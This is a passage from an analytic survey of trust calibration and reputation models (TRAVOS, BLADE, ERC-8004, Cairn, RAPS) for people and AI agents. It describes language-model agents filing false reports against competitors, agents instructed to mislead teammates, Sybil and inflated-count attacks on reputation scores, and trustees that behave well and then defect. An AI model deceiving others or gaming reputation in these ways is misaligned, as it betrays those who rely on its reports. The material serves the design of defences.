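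Muir and Moray found that distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component of the plant. Operators seem to have judged each piece of equipment as a whole. A chatbot has one name and one interface for everything it does, so a person who asks it about both trivia and mathematics has no separate pieces of equipment to judge.

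Good impressions also carry over from one task to the next. In the experiment with grammar, travel and pictures, a person whose estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next about three to four points higher. Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as a departure from rational updating, because the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems too strict. The same assistant did all three tasks, and partial pooling would let a person who hadn't yet seen it plan travel rely a little on its record in grammar. How much to rely on that record depends on how far the assistant's abilities vary, which the person can't know after one task. Here the abilities varied so much that even modest carry-over misled people.

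### First impressions

If early episodes count for more than later ones, people could end up trusting two systems differently even if both have the same number of successes and failures. Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues tested this with a housing website in *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (2021). Their 201 participants each took part in three sessions in a week, and in each session they looked for two homes that met a list of requirements. They could search twelve listings by hand or ask an intelligent system for a suggestion. Within a session, the system's suggestions were either all correct or all incorrect. Eight groups of about 25 people covered every possible order of good and bad sessions, and participants filled in a trust questionnaire after each session.

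Average trust over the week was significantly higher in the group whose only good session came first than in the group whose only good session came last. Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that first impressions are highly influential. But the same difference would appear if people gave every session equal weight. The following table applies the rule of succession, counting each session as one episode.

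| Only good session | Trust after session 1 | After session 2 | After session 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Second | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

All three trusters finish at 0.40. Their averages differ because an early success raises every later report, while a late success raises only the last report. Trust at the end of the third session would be a better test of whether the first impression had lasted. Among the groups with two good sessions, average trust did not differ significantly with the order of the sessions, which is hard to reconcile with a strong effect of first impressions.

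Tolmeijer and colleagues cite other evidence for such an effect, from work by Desai and others in which a robot's early unreliability damaged trust more than later unreliability did. The effect of a bad start can also last simply because people stop asking the system for help. In the group that never got a good suggestion, 54% asked for help with the first home but only 29% with the last, so most of them would not have found out if the system had improved in a fourth session.

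People who kept using the system did change their minds. In the group with a bad session followed by two good ones, trust rose after the second session and again after the third. Trust recovered much better than in the betting game. One likely reason is that participants could check a suggested home against the list of requirements before submitting it. They submitted 62% of the suggestions they opened in good sessions and only 15% in bad ones, so most of the system's mistakes did them little harm. The housing system also never showed 90% confidence in a wrong answer.

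### Trust over weeks and months

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, and de Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that the same is true of most research on AI-assisted decisions. Longer studies show less regular change. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students learning to use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. After a first lecture with it, 49.3% trusted it more than before and 16.9% trusted it less. After extended use, 39.4% reported a further increase in trust and 36.6% reported a decrease.

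This doesn't necessarily mean the students gave failures extra weight. If the early tasks were easy, trust should fall when harder ones expose more errors. A student who expected too much at first should also lose trust as she learns, even if she weights every outcome correctly.

Experience can make trust more specific, as well as raise or lower it. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and found that their views of AI's reliability, its safety with data and the ethics of using it diverged over time. People came to see AI as more reliable, but whether they considered its use cheating still depended heavily on the setting. The waves had only 21, 36 and 23 respondents, so the exact trends are uncertain.

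In interviews for *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), 15 researchers thought aloud while using AI tools in the early stages of a project. Eleven had to keep re-establishing their trust by checking the output, and ten used the tools only for low-stakes work, such as getting an overview of a field. Under the beta model, each check should matter less than the one before. The researchers' trust did not seem to build up this way, perhaps because each new question felt like a new kind of task.

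Professionals who use one system for the same job every day have a better chance to build up a record of its performance. In *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025), Kahr and colleagues studied logistics experts who worked with an AI planning system at the freight company DB Schenker. According to de Jong's summary, the experts came to trust the system over time despite recognising its imperfections. Their trust also depended on how transparent and consistent the system was, and on their own values in dealing with other people. This doesn't fit the view that every visible failure does lasting damage to trust. An expert who knows where a system goes wrong can correct those plans and rely on the rest.

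Company records offer far more data, but they measure behaviour, not trust. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes a study with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing its traditional forecasting model with an AI system. The researchers, who also ran two laboratory experiments, conclude that planners' perceptions of AI influence how they adjust its forecasts. But an adjustment doesn't necessarily indicate distrust, because the planner may know about a sale that isn't in the system's data.

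### When people never learn the outcome

In nearly all the laboratory studies, participants found out at once whether the machine had been right. Guo and Yang list this as a limitation of their model. At work, people may find out months later or not at all.

In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments in which a total of 1,511 people estimated how likely it was that a couple who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants then saw the prediction of an AI system that was about 79% accurate and could revise their own. Some learned the outcomes and others did not. The researchers measured trust by how far people moved towards the AI's prediction. Learning the outcomes increased this movement by about 0.3 standard deviations, while explanations of how the AI had reached its predictions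 had no reliable effect. The increase presumably depends on the AI being better than the participants, since the outcomes of a poor system would give people less reason to follow it.

Learning the outcomes improved people's predictions only slightly, and in one of the two experiments the improvement could have been due to chance. Learning them also made people's reactions more extreme. The share of revisions that went beyond the AI's own prediction rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. People often turned against the AI after following advice that proved worse than their first guess. But a single outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast was. If a person predicts 80%, the AI predicts 60% and the couple want a second date, the person looks better, even if 60% was the more accurate estimate of the couple's chances.

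People who never learn the outcomes have to judge the machine by something else. Ahn and colleagues cite research by Lu and Yin, who found that people with little feedback use their own agreement with a model as a sign of its reliability. This can mislead them badly. Suppose a user is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions and an AI is right about 90%, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in

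0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

of cases. If the user counts each agreement as a success, her trust level will settle near 0.66, however long the record. A user who is right only 60% of the time would settle near 0.58, so the people with most to gain from the AI would trust it least.

If a person and a machine tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement leads the person to trust the machine too much. A programmer who overlooks the same kind of security flaw as her coding agent will agree with it that the code is fine, and she will trust it more after each flaw they both miss.

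## Trust on the word of others: how TRAVOS weighs reputation

A TRAVOS agent asks others about the trustee when its confidence in its own estimate is too low. Each agent it asks, called a reputation source, reports how many successes and how many failures it has seen.

The simplest way to use these answers is to add them to the truster's own counts and apply the usual formula to the totals. Take the web-content provider with three successes and no failures, which had a trust level of 0.80 and a confidence of 0.42. If one source reports 12 successes and 4 failures and another reports 15 and 6, the totals are 30 successes and 10 failures. With this extra evidence, the trust level drops to 31/42, or 0.74, but the confidence rises to about 0.87.

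In *An Investigation into Trust & Reputation for Agent-Based Virtual Organisations*, Teacy (2005) designed the method so that it doesn't matter which source saw which episode. Forty agents that each saw one episode can pool their counts and reach the same trust level as one agent that saw all forty.

### When adding the counts works

Teacy and colleagues state two conditions for relying on reputation. The trustee must behave the same way towards everyone, and the sources must report accurately what they saw. Either condition can fail for ordinary commercial reasons. A provider may put more effort into serving its largest customer, so a small customer can learn very little from that customer's honest praise. A source may exaggerate the merits of a business partner or understate those of a competitor.

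The method also needs everyone to define success and failure the same way. If a source counts a delivery five minutes late as a failure but the truster doesn't mind the delay, the source's count of failures is too high for the truster's purposes. And the sources must report separate episodes. If two of them repeat what a third has told them, one failure is counted three times.

A truster often can't tell which of these things has gone wrong. But it can later check how well a source's reports predicted what happened, and TRAVOS relies on this instead of trying to detect lies.

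### How one report can swamp the rest

If the truster adds up the reported counts, the source that claims the most experience gets the most weight. Teacy and colleagues illustrate this problem with three beta distributions. The first represents the evidence the truster already has, and the other two represent alternative reports that one more source might give.

| Evidence | α | β | Trust level | Standard deviation |
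|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing evidence | 540 | 280 | 0.659 | 0.0165 |
| Modest report | 200 | 200 | 0.500 | 0.0250 |
| Inflated report | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.500 | 0.0050 |
| Existing evidence + modest report | 740 | 480 | 0.607 | 0.0140 |
| Existing evidence + inflated report | 5,540 | 5,280 | 0.512 | 0.0048 |

Both reports give a success rate of one half. The modest report moves the trust level about a third of the way to one half, while the inflated one moves it almost all the way and practically erases the effect of more than 800 earlier episodes. A dishonest source can therefore distort the trust level without inventing an extreme success rate, because claiming a great deal of experience is enough and takes no effort.

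The last column makes this worse. The standard deviation measures the width of the curve, and it falls from 0.0165 to 0.0048 when the truster accepts the inflated report, so the truster becomes more confident as well as more wrong. (The paper's text says that combining opinions increases the variance, but its own figures show a decrease. An increase is possible when short records conflict, for example when one source reports three successes and another three failures.)

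### Scoring the source

TRAVOS discounts each report according to how accurate similar reports from the same source have been. Suppose a source reports 18 successes and 2 failures from a provider. This corresponds to a beta distribution with α = 19 and β = 3, which has a mean of 0.864.

The truster first looks for similar past reports, since it may never have received this exact one before. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into five equal bins and treats reports whose averages fall in the same bin as alike. The present report belongs in the top bin, from 0.8 to 1. The truster then reviews the times this source gave a top-bin report about a provider that the truster went on to use. Suppose there were ten such interactions, and nine went well.

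From these outcomes the truster builds a second beta distribution, which shows how often providers succeed when this source praises them. The source's accuracy, ρ, is the share of the area under that curve that lies inside the bin. With s successes and f failures after top-bin reports,

ρ = ∫ xˢ(1 − x)ᶠ dx (from 0.8 to 1) ÷ ∫ xˢ(1 − x)ᶠ dx (from 0 to 1)

If a source's praise was right nine times and wrong once, ρ is only 0.68, because ten outcomes leave a real possibility that the long-run rate is below 0.8.

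Next, the truster pulls the report towards the uniform distribution, which has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289. If the report has average E and standard deviation σ, the adjusted values are

Ē = 0.5 + ρ(E − 0.5)

σ̄ = 0.289 + ρ(σ − 0.289)

In the example, the average moves from 0.864 to 0.746 and the standard deviation from 0.072 to 0.141. Finally, the truster converts the adjusted curve back into counts. A beta distribution with this average and standard deviation has

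α + β = Ē(1 − Ē)/σ̄² − 1

which comes to 8.45. Multiplying by Ē gives an α of 6.3, and the remaining 2.1 is β. After subtracting the 1 that each contains from the uniform prior, the truster has 5.3 successes and 1.1 failures. The source's twenty episodes count as about six and a half, and the truster adds them to its own record as if it had seen them itself. If it had three successes of its own, its trust level would be 0.81. Taking the report at face value would have given 0.88.

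The next table shows how TRAVOS weighs the same report from sources with different histories. The last column gives the trust level of a truster with no other evidence.

| Outcomes after earlier top-bin reports | ρ | Successes added | Failures added | Trust level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| 9 of 10 went well | 0.68 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| 27 of 30 went well | 0.89 | 11.4 | 1.6 | 0.82 |
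| 3 of 10 went well | 0.0002 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.50 |

TRAVOS gives an untested source a starting weight of 0.2, because each bin covers a fifth of the range. At that weight, a report based on twenty episodes counts as roughly one episode. A source has practically no influence if the interactions that followed its praise failed seven times in ten.

The adjustment also reduces inflated counts much more than modest ones. At a ρ of 0.68, the inflated report of about 10,000 episodes counts as only 24 episodes. This protection weakens quickly as ρ approaches 1, and the same report counts as about 220 episodes at a ρ of 0.9 and about 4,100 at 0.99. In the middle bin, a source needs more than 150 later outcomes to reach 0.99, but once it does, a single inflated report from it could still outweigh everyone else's.

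Because TRAVOS scores each bin separately, it can rate a source's praise as reliable and its criticism as unreliable, a pattern we would expect from a company that describes its partners fairly and slanders its rivals. But the bins can also make TRAVOS underrate an honest source. If the providers that a source places in the top bin succeed almost exactly 80% of the time, their average lies on the edge of the bin, so about half the curve falls outside it and ρ stays near one half however honest the source is.

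A more serious weakness is that a source can get a high ρ without knowing anything about individual providers. Suppose providers succeed 90% of the time on average, and a source reports 900 successes and 100 failures for each. If the truster acts on a hundred of these reports and 90 of the interactions succeed, ρ is above 0.99 and each further report counts as more than 700 episodes. An honest warning about one bad provider, based on forty episodes, would then hardly change the truster's estimate. In Lee and See's terms, the source is well calibrated but has no resolution, and ρ measures only calibration.

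### TRAVOS against majority filtering

The main alternative is to compare the sources with each other. Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska added a filter of this kind to the Beta Reputation System in 2004. The original system adds up everyone's ratings, and the filter removes ratings that deviate significantly from the average. The filter needs no history with any source, so it works immediately, but it depends on most sources being accurate.

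Teacy (2005) describes a case where that assumption fails completely. If no honest agent has yet dealt with a provider, the only agents that will report on it are those with a reason to lie. A new provider could also create its own majority by setting up, say, ten fake sources that each report 18 successes and 2 failures. Adding the counts gives a trust level of 0.90, and majority filtering doesn't change this because the reports all agree. In TRAVOS each fake source starts with a ρ of 0.2, so the ten together produce a trust level of 0.68, and even a hundred would raise it only to about 0.7. The provider would do better if each fake source claimed just one success. With enough such reports, the trust level would approach 0.84, because the adjustment shrinks the implied failures even more than the successes.

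Teacy and colleagues compared the two systems in a simulated market with 101 providers and 20 reputation sources. The providers' real success rates ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Accurate sources reported what they had seen. Noisy sources added random errors to the average of their reports. Lying sources inverted their reports, so if they had seen a provider succeed 90% of the time, they reported a 10% success rate. The researchers tested five groups of sources: all accurate, half accurate and half noisy, all noisy, half accurate and half lying, and all lying.

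In each run, a consumer with no direct experience of the providers estimated every provider's success rate, and the researchers recorded the average error. They repeated each experiment 50 times and varied how much history the consumer had with each source. For comparison, a consumer that assigns 0.5 to every provider has an average error of about 0.25, and one that fully believes the liars has an average error of about 0.5.

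Whenever some sources were lying, TRAVOS did at least as well as the Beta Reputation System. Its errors shrank as the consumer gained experience with the sources, while the Beta Reputation System's stayed the same because it doesn't learn which sources are reliable. Both systems beat the consumer that always answered 0.5 when half the sources lied, but did worse than that consumer when all of them lied, though TRAVOS did less badly.

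The Beta Reputation System had a small but statistically significant advantage over TRAVOS when all the sources were noisy and the consumer had fewer than ten past interactions with each. Teacy and colleagues think this is because the random errors averaged out to zero. The average of twenty noisy reports is then a good estimate, and dropping the outliers improves it. TRAVOS lost useful evidence because it discounted reports from sources with which the consumer had little experience.

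In another set of experiments, the consumer also had direct experience of the providers and ten past interactions with each source. When half the sources lied, consulting the sources made the consumer's estimates temporarily worse than using direct experience alone, because ten interactions were too few for it to discount the liars completely. The problem disappeared with twenty. So a truster with some direct experience may be better off not consulting sources it barely knows.

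These simulations tested only simple liars. No source told the truth to build up a good score and then lied when it mattered, and none gave every provider the same report. The researchers also generated the consumer's history with the sources instead of letting the consumer's own choices produce it. Those choices matter because a consumer learns that a report was false only by using the provider anyway. If a source slanders a good provider and the consumer stays away, no outcome counts against the source.

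A truster that has used few providers also has little history for scoring anyone. Zhang's *Extensive Experimental Validation of a Personalized Approach for Coping with Unfair Ratings* lists this among the situations a filter has to handle, along with dishonest majorities, sellers who vary their behaviour and buyers who submit many ratings. TRAVOS was built for dishonest majorities and has some defence against inflated counts, but it needs the truster to have experience and assumes that sellers' behaviour doesn't change.

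### Is a consistent liar useful?

The lying sources in the simulation inverted their reports, so anyone who knew this could have inverted them back and recovered the truth. TRAVOS learns to ignore such sources, so it loses all the information in their reports.

TRAVOS discards useful information most clearly in the case where only 3 of 10 providers did well after the source had praised them. To calculate ρ, the truster builds a beta distribution from those ten outcomes. Its average is 4/12, or 0.33, which means that providers praised by this source succeed about a third of the time. TRAVOS uses this distribution only to reject the report and then goes back to 0.5, although 0.33 is the better estimate.

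The same thing happens with honest sources whose standards differ from the truster's. A strict source might count every late delivery as a failure and report 10 successes and 10 failures for providers that the truster finds good. If 18 of 20 such providers satisfied the truster, ρ is about 0.002 and TRAVOS discards the source, even though a middling report from it is strong evidence that the provider will satisfy the truster.

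BLADE, a model for online markets, lets buyers interpret such reports instead of discarding them. In *Bayesian Reputation Modeling in E-Marketplaces Sensitive to Subjectivity, Deception and Change*, Regan, Poupart and Cohen treat both the seller's qualities and each adviser's way of rating sellers as unknowns that the buyer learns. A buyer who has learned that an adviser gives middling ratings to good sellers can treat that adviser's next middling rating as evidence of a good seller. The same calculation works for harsh advisers and liars, because it requires only a stable relationship between what the adviser says and what the buyer later experiences.

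HABIT, which Teacy, Luck, Alex Rogers and Jennings published in 2012, takes a similar approach. It is a hierarchical model, meaning it estimates both each trustee's behaviour and how behaviour varies across trustees. The truster compares its own experience of various trustees with a source's reports about them. A good report from that source raises the truster's estimate for a new trustee if the two have risen and fallen together, and lowers it if they have moved in opposite directions.

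Reversing a liar's reports works only while the liar is consistent, and a liar who discovers the rule has an incentive to change. After calling twenty good providers bad, it can truthfully call its own incompetent partner bad, and a truster who reverses the report will hire the partner. Ignoring the source would have avoided this. A source can also exploit TRAVOS by telling the truth until its ρ is high, but it has to supply useful information in the meantime. Reinterpretation therefore seems clearly better for honest sources with unusual standards, whose habits are stable because they have no reason to mislead. For sources with a motive to deceive, TRAVOS's cruder rule loses some accuracy but is safer.

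### Paying for honest reports

The discussion so far has assumed that sources answer whenever asked, but an agent gains nothing directly by helping others and may prefer to use their reports without contributing any. Teacy discusses two proposals for giving agents a reason to report. In one, suggested by Jurca and Faltings in 2003, trusters pay for a report only if it matches the next one about the same trustee from a different source. An honest source can then expect to be paid as long as most other sources are honest. Teacy objects that the scheme fails if most sources lie, if liars coordinate their reports, or if one agent uses several identities to confirm its own story.

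In a scheme that Dash and colleagues proposed in 2004, a central institution assigns suppliers to customers. Each customer tells the institution what it wants and what it knows about the suppliers, then pays or receives money according to how its information affected everyone's results. A customer that cares only about its own supplier therefore does best by being honest. A customer that also wants a rival to get a bad supplier can still lie without penalty if the lie doesn't affect its own assignment.

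### Reputation records for AI agents

Language-model agents now hire each other and use tools published by strangers, so developers have started to build reputation records for them. The negotiating agents in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* don't need such records because, unlike most agents, they can all watch each other's dealings.

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a public record on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain jointly and nobody can secretly edit. The record has one registry for agents' identities, one for feedback from their clients and one for independent checks of their work. The proposal leaves the calculation of scores mostly to outside services. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, lets readers select which reviewers to include and warns that otherwise anyone can inflate a fake agent's reputation by creating many reviewers,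 which security researchers call a Sybil attack. The draft leaves the scoring of reviewers to systems that other people are expected to build.

The standard went live in January 2026. By 13 May, more than 170,000 agents had registered on three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, and the registries held over 150,000 pieces of feedback. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all of these records and found that reviewers were not yet being scored. An agent can't review itself from its owner's account, but the owner can open another account and review it from there.

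The blockchain registry can summarise feedback as a plain average, which is even easier to manipulate than TRAVOS's simple method. A false report in TRAVOS can claim too many episodes, but each episode is still a success or a failure, whereas the registry accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would not help much, since the typical agent needs only one more perfect rating to reach an average of 90, and posting a rating on Base costs about a quarter of a cent.

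Reviewers also use the same field for marks out of 5, marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars, so an average of the ratings would be useless even if every reviewer were honest. Under the label "review" on Ethereum, for example, the median value is 4, but a quarter of the values are 86 or higher.

To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's account got its first money. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base because their funding came from a shared origin. When they removed the flagged reviews, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base had no feedback left. A shared origin doesn't prove collusion, since a company might fund accounts for many genuine users. But at least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, so there is little evidence that most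 of these reviewers ever used the agents they rated.

TRAVOS's filter would help here by giving an unknown reviewer very little weight, but a truster can raise that weight only by following up the reviewer's reports. The 3,073 reviewers on Base had each rated about nine agents on average, so a truster would have to hire most of the agents that one reviewer had rated to learn whether to believe that reviewer. Trusters could share their scores of reviewers, but then they would have to decide whose scores to trust. Requiring proof of payment, as Xiong and colleagues recommend, avoids this regress and makes each fake review more expensive.

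*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a shared record of how well tools, data sources and agents perform, which limits how much each rating can affect a score. An agent looks up a tool before using it and submits a rating between 0 and 1 afterwards. Cairn adds the rating to a beta distribution as at most one episode, so nobody can claim 10,000 episodes in a single report. It also pulls the published score towards 0.5 when there is little evidence, so one rating of zero lowers a new tool's score only from 0.5 to 0.458.

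But Cairn doesn't score the raters, so it depends on an honest majority. In simulations, agents that gave all their peers a rating of zero did almost no damage while they were a small minority. As their share approached half, the system began to condemn nearly all the honest agents. The Beta Reputation System has the same weakness, and automated raters make it more pressing because one person can run thousands of them. Raters that use the same language model may also share its mistakes, in which case a thousand honest ratings are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent ones.

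Chard and colleagues also measured what happens when agents use the scores to choose partners. When agents chose partners at random, the system identified persistent liars perfectly. When they dealt only with partners that had a score of at least 0.5 and a minimum amount of evidence, it identified almost none, because agents with low scores got no more work and so produced no more evidence. When they chose partners with a probability proportional to their score, the system identified liars nearly as well as with random choice, and bad agents got less work.

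Two other recent systems do score the agents that make reports. RAPS is a method for coordinating a team of language-model agents, from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*. Each agent keeps one beta distribution for how well a teammate works and another for how believable that teammate is as a witness. When a witness reports on a third agent, the truster divides the gap between the witness's estimate and its own by their combined uncertainty:

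|witness's average − own average| ÷ √(witness's variance + own variance)

If the result is above a set limit, the report counts against the witness. The truster ignores reports from witnesses it doesn't already trust. It multiplies the counts in the reports it accepts by a fraction, so that hearsay can't outweigh its own experience.

TRAVOS compares a report with what happens afterwards, while RAPS compares it with what the truster already believes. The RAPS test gives an immediate answer, but it penalises an accurate witness when the truster's belief is wrong. Suppose a truster has seen 8 successes and 2 failures from an agent that has since had a bad update, and a witness reports 2 successes and 18 failures from the past week. The test result is about 4.4, so the report would be rejected under most limits, even though the witness has the more useful evidence.

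In tests of RAPS on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, a team of five truthful agents answered 88.2% correctly. After the researchers replaced three of them with agents instructed to mislead, the team still scored 83.0%, compared with 33.3% for a version without the reputation system. But the reputation system also includes each agent's own checks of its teammates' work, so removing the whole system doesn't show how much of the benefit came from discounting unreliable witnesses.

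The simulations in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) come closer to TRAVOS. Language-model agents competed in social media marketing, chatbot services and fishing, and could report each other for breaking the rules. Some agents had been trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to these markets. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, these agents filed many false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. When every report got the accused agent removed, well-behaved agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones.

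One remedy was to give each agent a score as a reporter. If a checking program has confirmed v of its reports and rejected f, the score is

(v + 2)/(v + f + 3)

This is a beta average with a starting value of 2/3. A report from an agent with a low score may not trigger a check. But an agent can keep a usable score by mixing true reports with false ones. With ten confirmed reports and four rejected ones, its score is 0.71, which is above the starting value. So Ye and Steinhardt also tested a version in which each rejected report carries more weight than the last. If the first counts as three rejections, the second as six and so on, the same agent's score is 0.28.

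The escalating version was the best or second best of five methods in 11 of 12 settings. However, the score it gives a reporter is no longer an estimate of the reporter's accuracy. An honest reporter that makes mistakes in 4% of its reports has a score of 0.76 after a hundred reports but 0.28 after a thousand, although its accuracy has not changed. The simulations lasted 15 rounds, too short for this to matter much. In a market that runs for years, the rule would eventually give almost no weight to the most experienced honest reporters unless old mistakes expired.

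## When a good record stops being a guide

The rule of succession assumes that the trustee's success rate is fixed. Teacy and colleagues built TRAVOS on that assumption but expected it to fail, because some agents would change strategy over time and very old experience might no longer be relevant. A success rate can drift for reasons unrelated to the truster, as when a provider's servers become overloaded. A truster can usually detect this drift by giving more weight to recent episodes. But a trustee may also behave well to gain trust and stop once it has achieved its goal, in which case the record may contain no warning.

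### Forgetting old episodes

To cope with drift, Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, use a forgetting factor λ, a number between 0 and 1. The truster multiplies both of her counts by λ before she adds each new outcome. After a success, the counts become

λm + 1 and λn

and after a failure they become

λm and λn + 1

An outcome from k episodes ago therefore counts as λᵏ of an episode. If λ is 1, the truster forgets nothing, and if it is 0, only the latest outcome counts.

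She still needs to store only two numbers, but the order of the outcomes now matters. The table shows how much the order changes the programmer's trust level after 57 successes and 3 failures.

| λ | Most evidence the counts can hold | Trust level if the 3 failures came first | Trust level if they came last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | 0.935 | 0.935 |
| 0.98 | 50 episodes | 0.948 | 0.894 |
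| 0.9 | 10 episodes | 0.916 | 0.690 |
| 0.5 | 2 episodes | 0.750 | 0.313 |

The second column comes from adding up the weights of all past episodes:

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ)

With a λ of 0.9, the programmer can't have more than ten episodes' worth of evidence, however long she uses the agent. Even a perfect record can't raise her trust level above 11/12, or about 0.917. TRAVOS's confidence γ, at a margin of 0.1, can't rise above 0.89. A TRAVOS agent with a minimum confidence of 0.95 would therefore never stop asking others for their opinions.

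This loss of evidence can lead to bad decisions. Suppose the coding agent succeeds at 95% of tasks and never changes. With a λ of 0.9, the programmer's trust level averages 0.875, below her break-even point of 0.909. A single failure after a long clean run lowers it to 0.83, and the agent then needs 23 successes in a row to get back above the break-even point. She would spend most of her time avoiding an agent that is worth using.

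The right decay factor λ depends on how quickly the trustee changes, which the truster usually doesn't know. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) discusses a proposal to set λ at 1 − 1/k, where k is roughly the number of episodes over which it makes sense to treat behaviour as constant. For 50 episodes, this gives 0.98. But the proposal includes no method for estimating k. λ also discounts evidence by episode, not by time. At a λ of 0.9, a failure loses nearly all its weight within minutes for a program that calls a service a thousand times an hour, but keeps more than a quarter of its weight after a year for a person who delegates one database migration a month.

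### Trustees that switch between states

Some trustees jump between a few ways of behaving rather than drifting gradually. A server may work normally most of the time and reject nearly every request during maintenance. In *HMM-based Trust Model*, ElSalamouny, Sassone and Nielsen represent such a trustee with a hidden Markov model. The trustee is always in one of several states, each with its own success rate, and it has a fixed probability of moving from one state to another after each episode. The truster sees only the outcomes and has to infer the state.

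In one of their examples, a trustee succeeds 95% of the time in its good state and 5% of the time in its bad state. After each episode, it has a 10% chance of leaving the good state and a 12% chance of leaving the bad one. After a long run of successes, a truster who knows these numbers should expect the next episode to succeed with probability 0.86. One failure lowers this to 0.38, because the failure is much more likely to have come from the bad state. A second failure lowers it to 0.18, but a single success then raises it to 0.69. No forgetting factor produces this combination of moderately high trust in good times and very quick reactions to a change.

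The numbers are hard to get. ElSalamouny and colleagues estimate them from past outcomes with a standard algorithm, which searches for the model that makes those outcomes most probable but may return one that is only better than similar models. The truster also can't learn what happens in the trustee's bad state unless the trustee has been in it. If all sixty episodes were successes, the model that best fits them is one in which the trustee never fails.

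Parhizkar, Nikravan and colleagues (2022), in *Using Change Detection to Adapt to Dynamically Changing Trustees*, compared these methods in simulations and added a simpler one. Their change detector keeps a running total of how far outcomes fall below the trustee's average so far, with a small allowance for chance. If the total drops far enough below its previous peak, the truster stops using that trustee. With their settings, the programmer's agent would have to fail about sixteen times in a row to set off the detector. A lower threshold would detect changes sooner but produce more false alarms.

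In each simulation, a truster repeatedly chose whichever of ten trustees had the highest trust level, until it had collected 500 successes. Two of the ten could switch between a good success rate (70% to 90%) and a bad one (10% to 30%). The table gives the percentage of interactions that failed.

| Method | Two random trustees turn bad | The two best trustees turn bad | Two trustees alternate at random |
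|---|---|---|---|
| No forgetting | 17.8 | 31.5 | 16.7 |
| Forgetting (λ = 0.8) | 17.1 | 30.0 | 18.4 |
| Hidden states | 18.1 | 31.0 | 17.9 |
| Change detection | 16.5 | 28.6 | 16.7 |

The change detector did best when trustees turned bad permanently, though Parhizkar and colleagues had tuned it on the case in the first column. It is weaker when trustees recover, because it doesn't go back to a trustee it has dropped. When eight of the ten trustees went through a bad spell and then improved, 23.7% of interactions failed with change detection and 21.5% with forgetting.

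The choice of method made a difference of at most three percentage points. Which trustees turned bad mattered far more. Part of the increase in the second column was unavoidable, since the truster had lost its two best options. But all four methods also react only after the truster has observed failures, and the truster gives the most work to the trustees with the best records. A malicious trustee can therefore do more damage if it first builds one of those records.

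### Good behaviour as an investment

In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), the economist Joel Sobel examines when to trust someone whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. In the simplest model, the trustee is either a friend, who wants what the truster wants and is always honest, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. An enemy may help with small matters so that the truster will rely on it for a large one.

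Suppose there are ten tasks, of which the first nine are worth 1 each and the last is worth 20. When the truster relies on the trustee for a task, she gains the task's value if it behaves well and loses that value if it behaves badly. If the trustee is an enemy, its payoff is the opposite of hers. One bad act exposes the enemy, and she never relies on it again. An enemy that cheats on the first task gains 1. An enemy that behaves well until the last task loses 9 and then gains 20, for a total of 11, so it waits.

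Friends and enemies therefore produce the same nine successes. If the truster was 60% sure at the start that the trustee was a friend, she should still be 60% sure, so her trust level for the tenth task should be 0.60. The rule of succession would give 10/11, or 0.91. It would have worked well for the first nine tasks but failed on the tenth, which mattered most. She should still rely on the trustee for that task because she gains 4 on average, but she should know that she is taking a 40% risk.

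The outcome changes if the truster starts out only 40% sure that the trustee is a friend. If good behaviour didn't change that belief, she would refuse to rely on the trustee for the large task, and an enemy would have no reason to behave well before it. Suppose a task worth 1 is followed by one worth 20. In the equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, an enemy behaves well on the small task two thirds of the time. A success then raises her belief from 40% to 50%. At 50% she is indifferent about the large task, and she relies on the trustee one time in ten, just often enough that an enemy is willing to wait for the large task some of the time.

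Here success is evidence, because a third of enemies would already have given themselves away. In general, if friends always succeed,

odds of a friend after a success = odds before ÷ probability that an enemy would also have succeeded

When that probability is 1, the odds don't move, and a thousand successes are worth no more than one.

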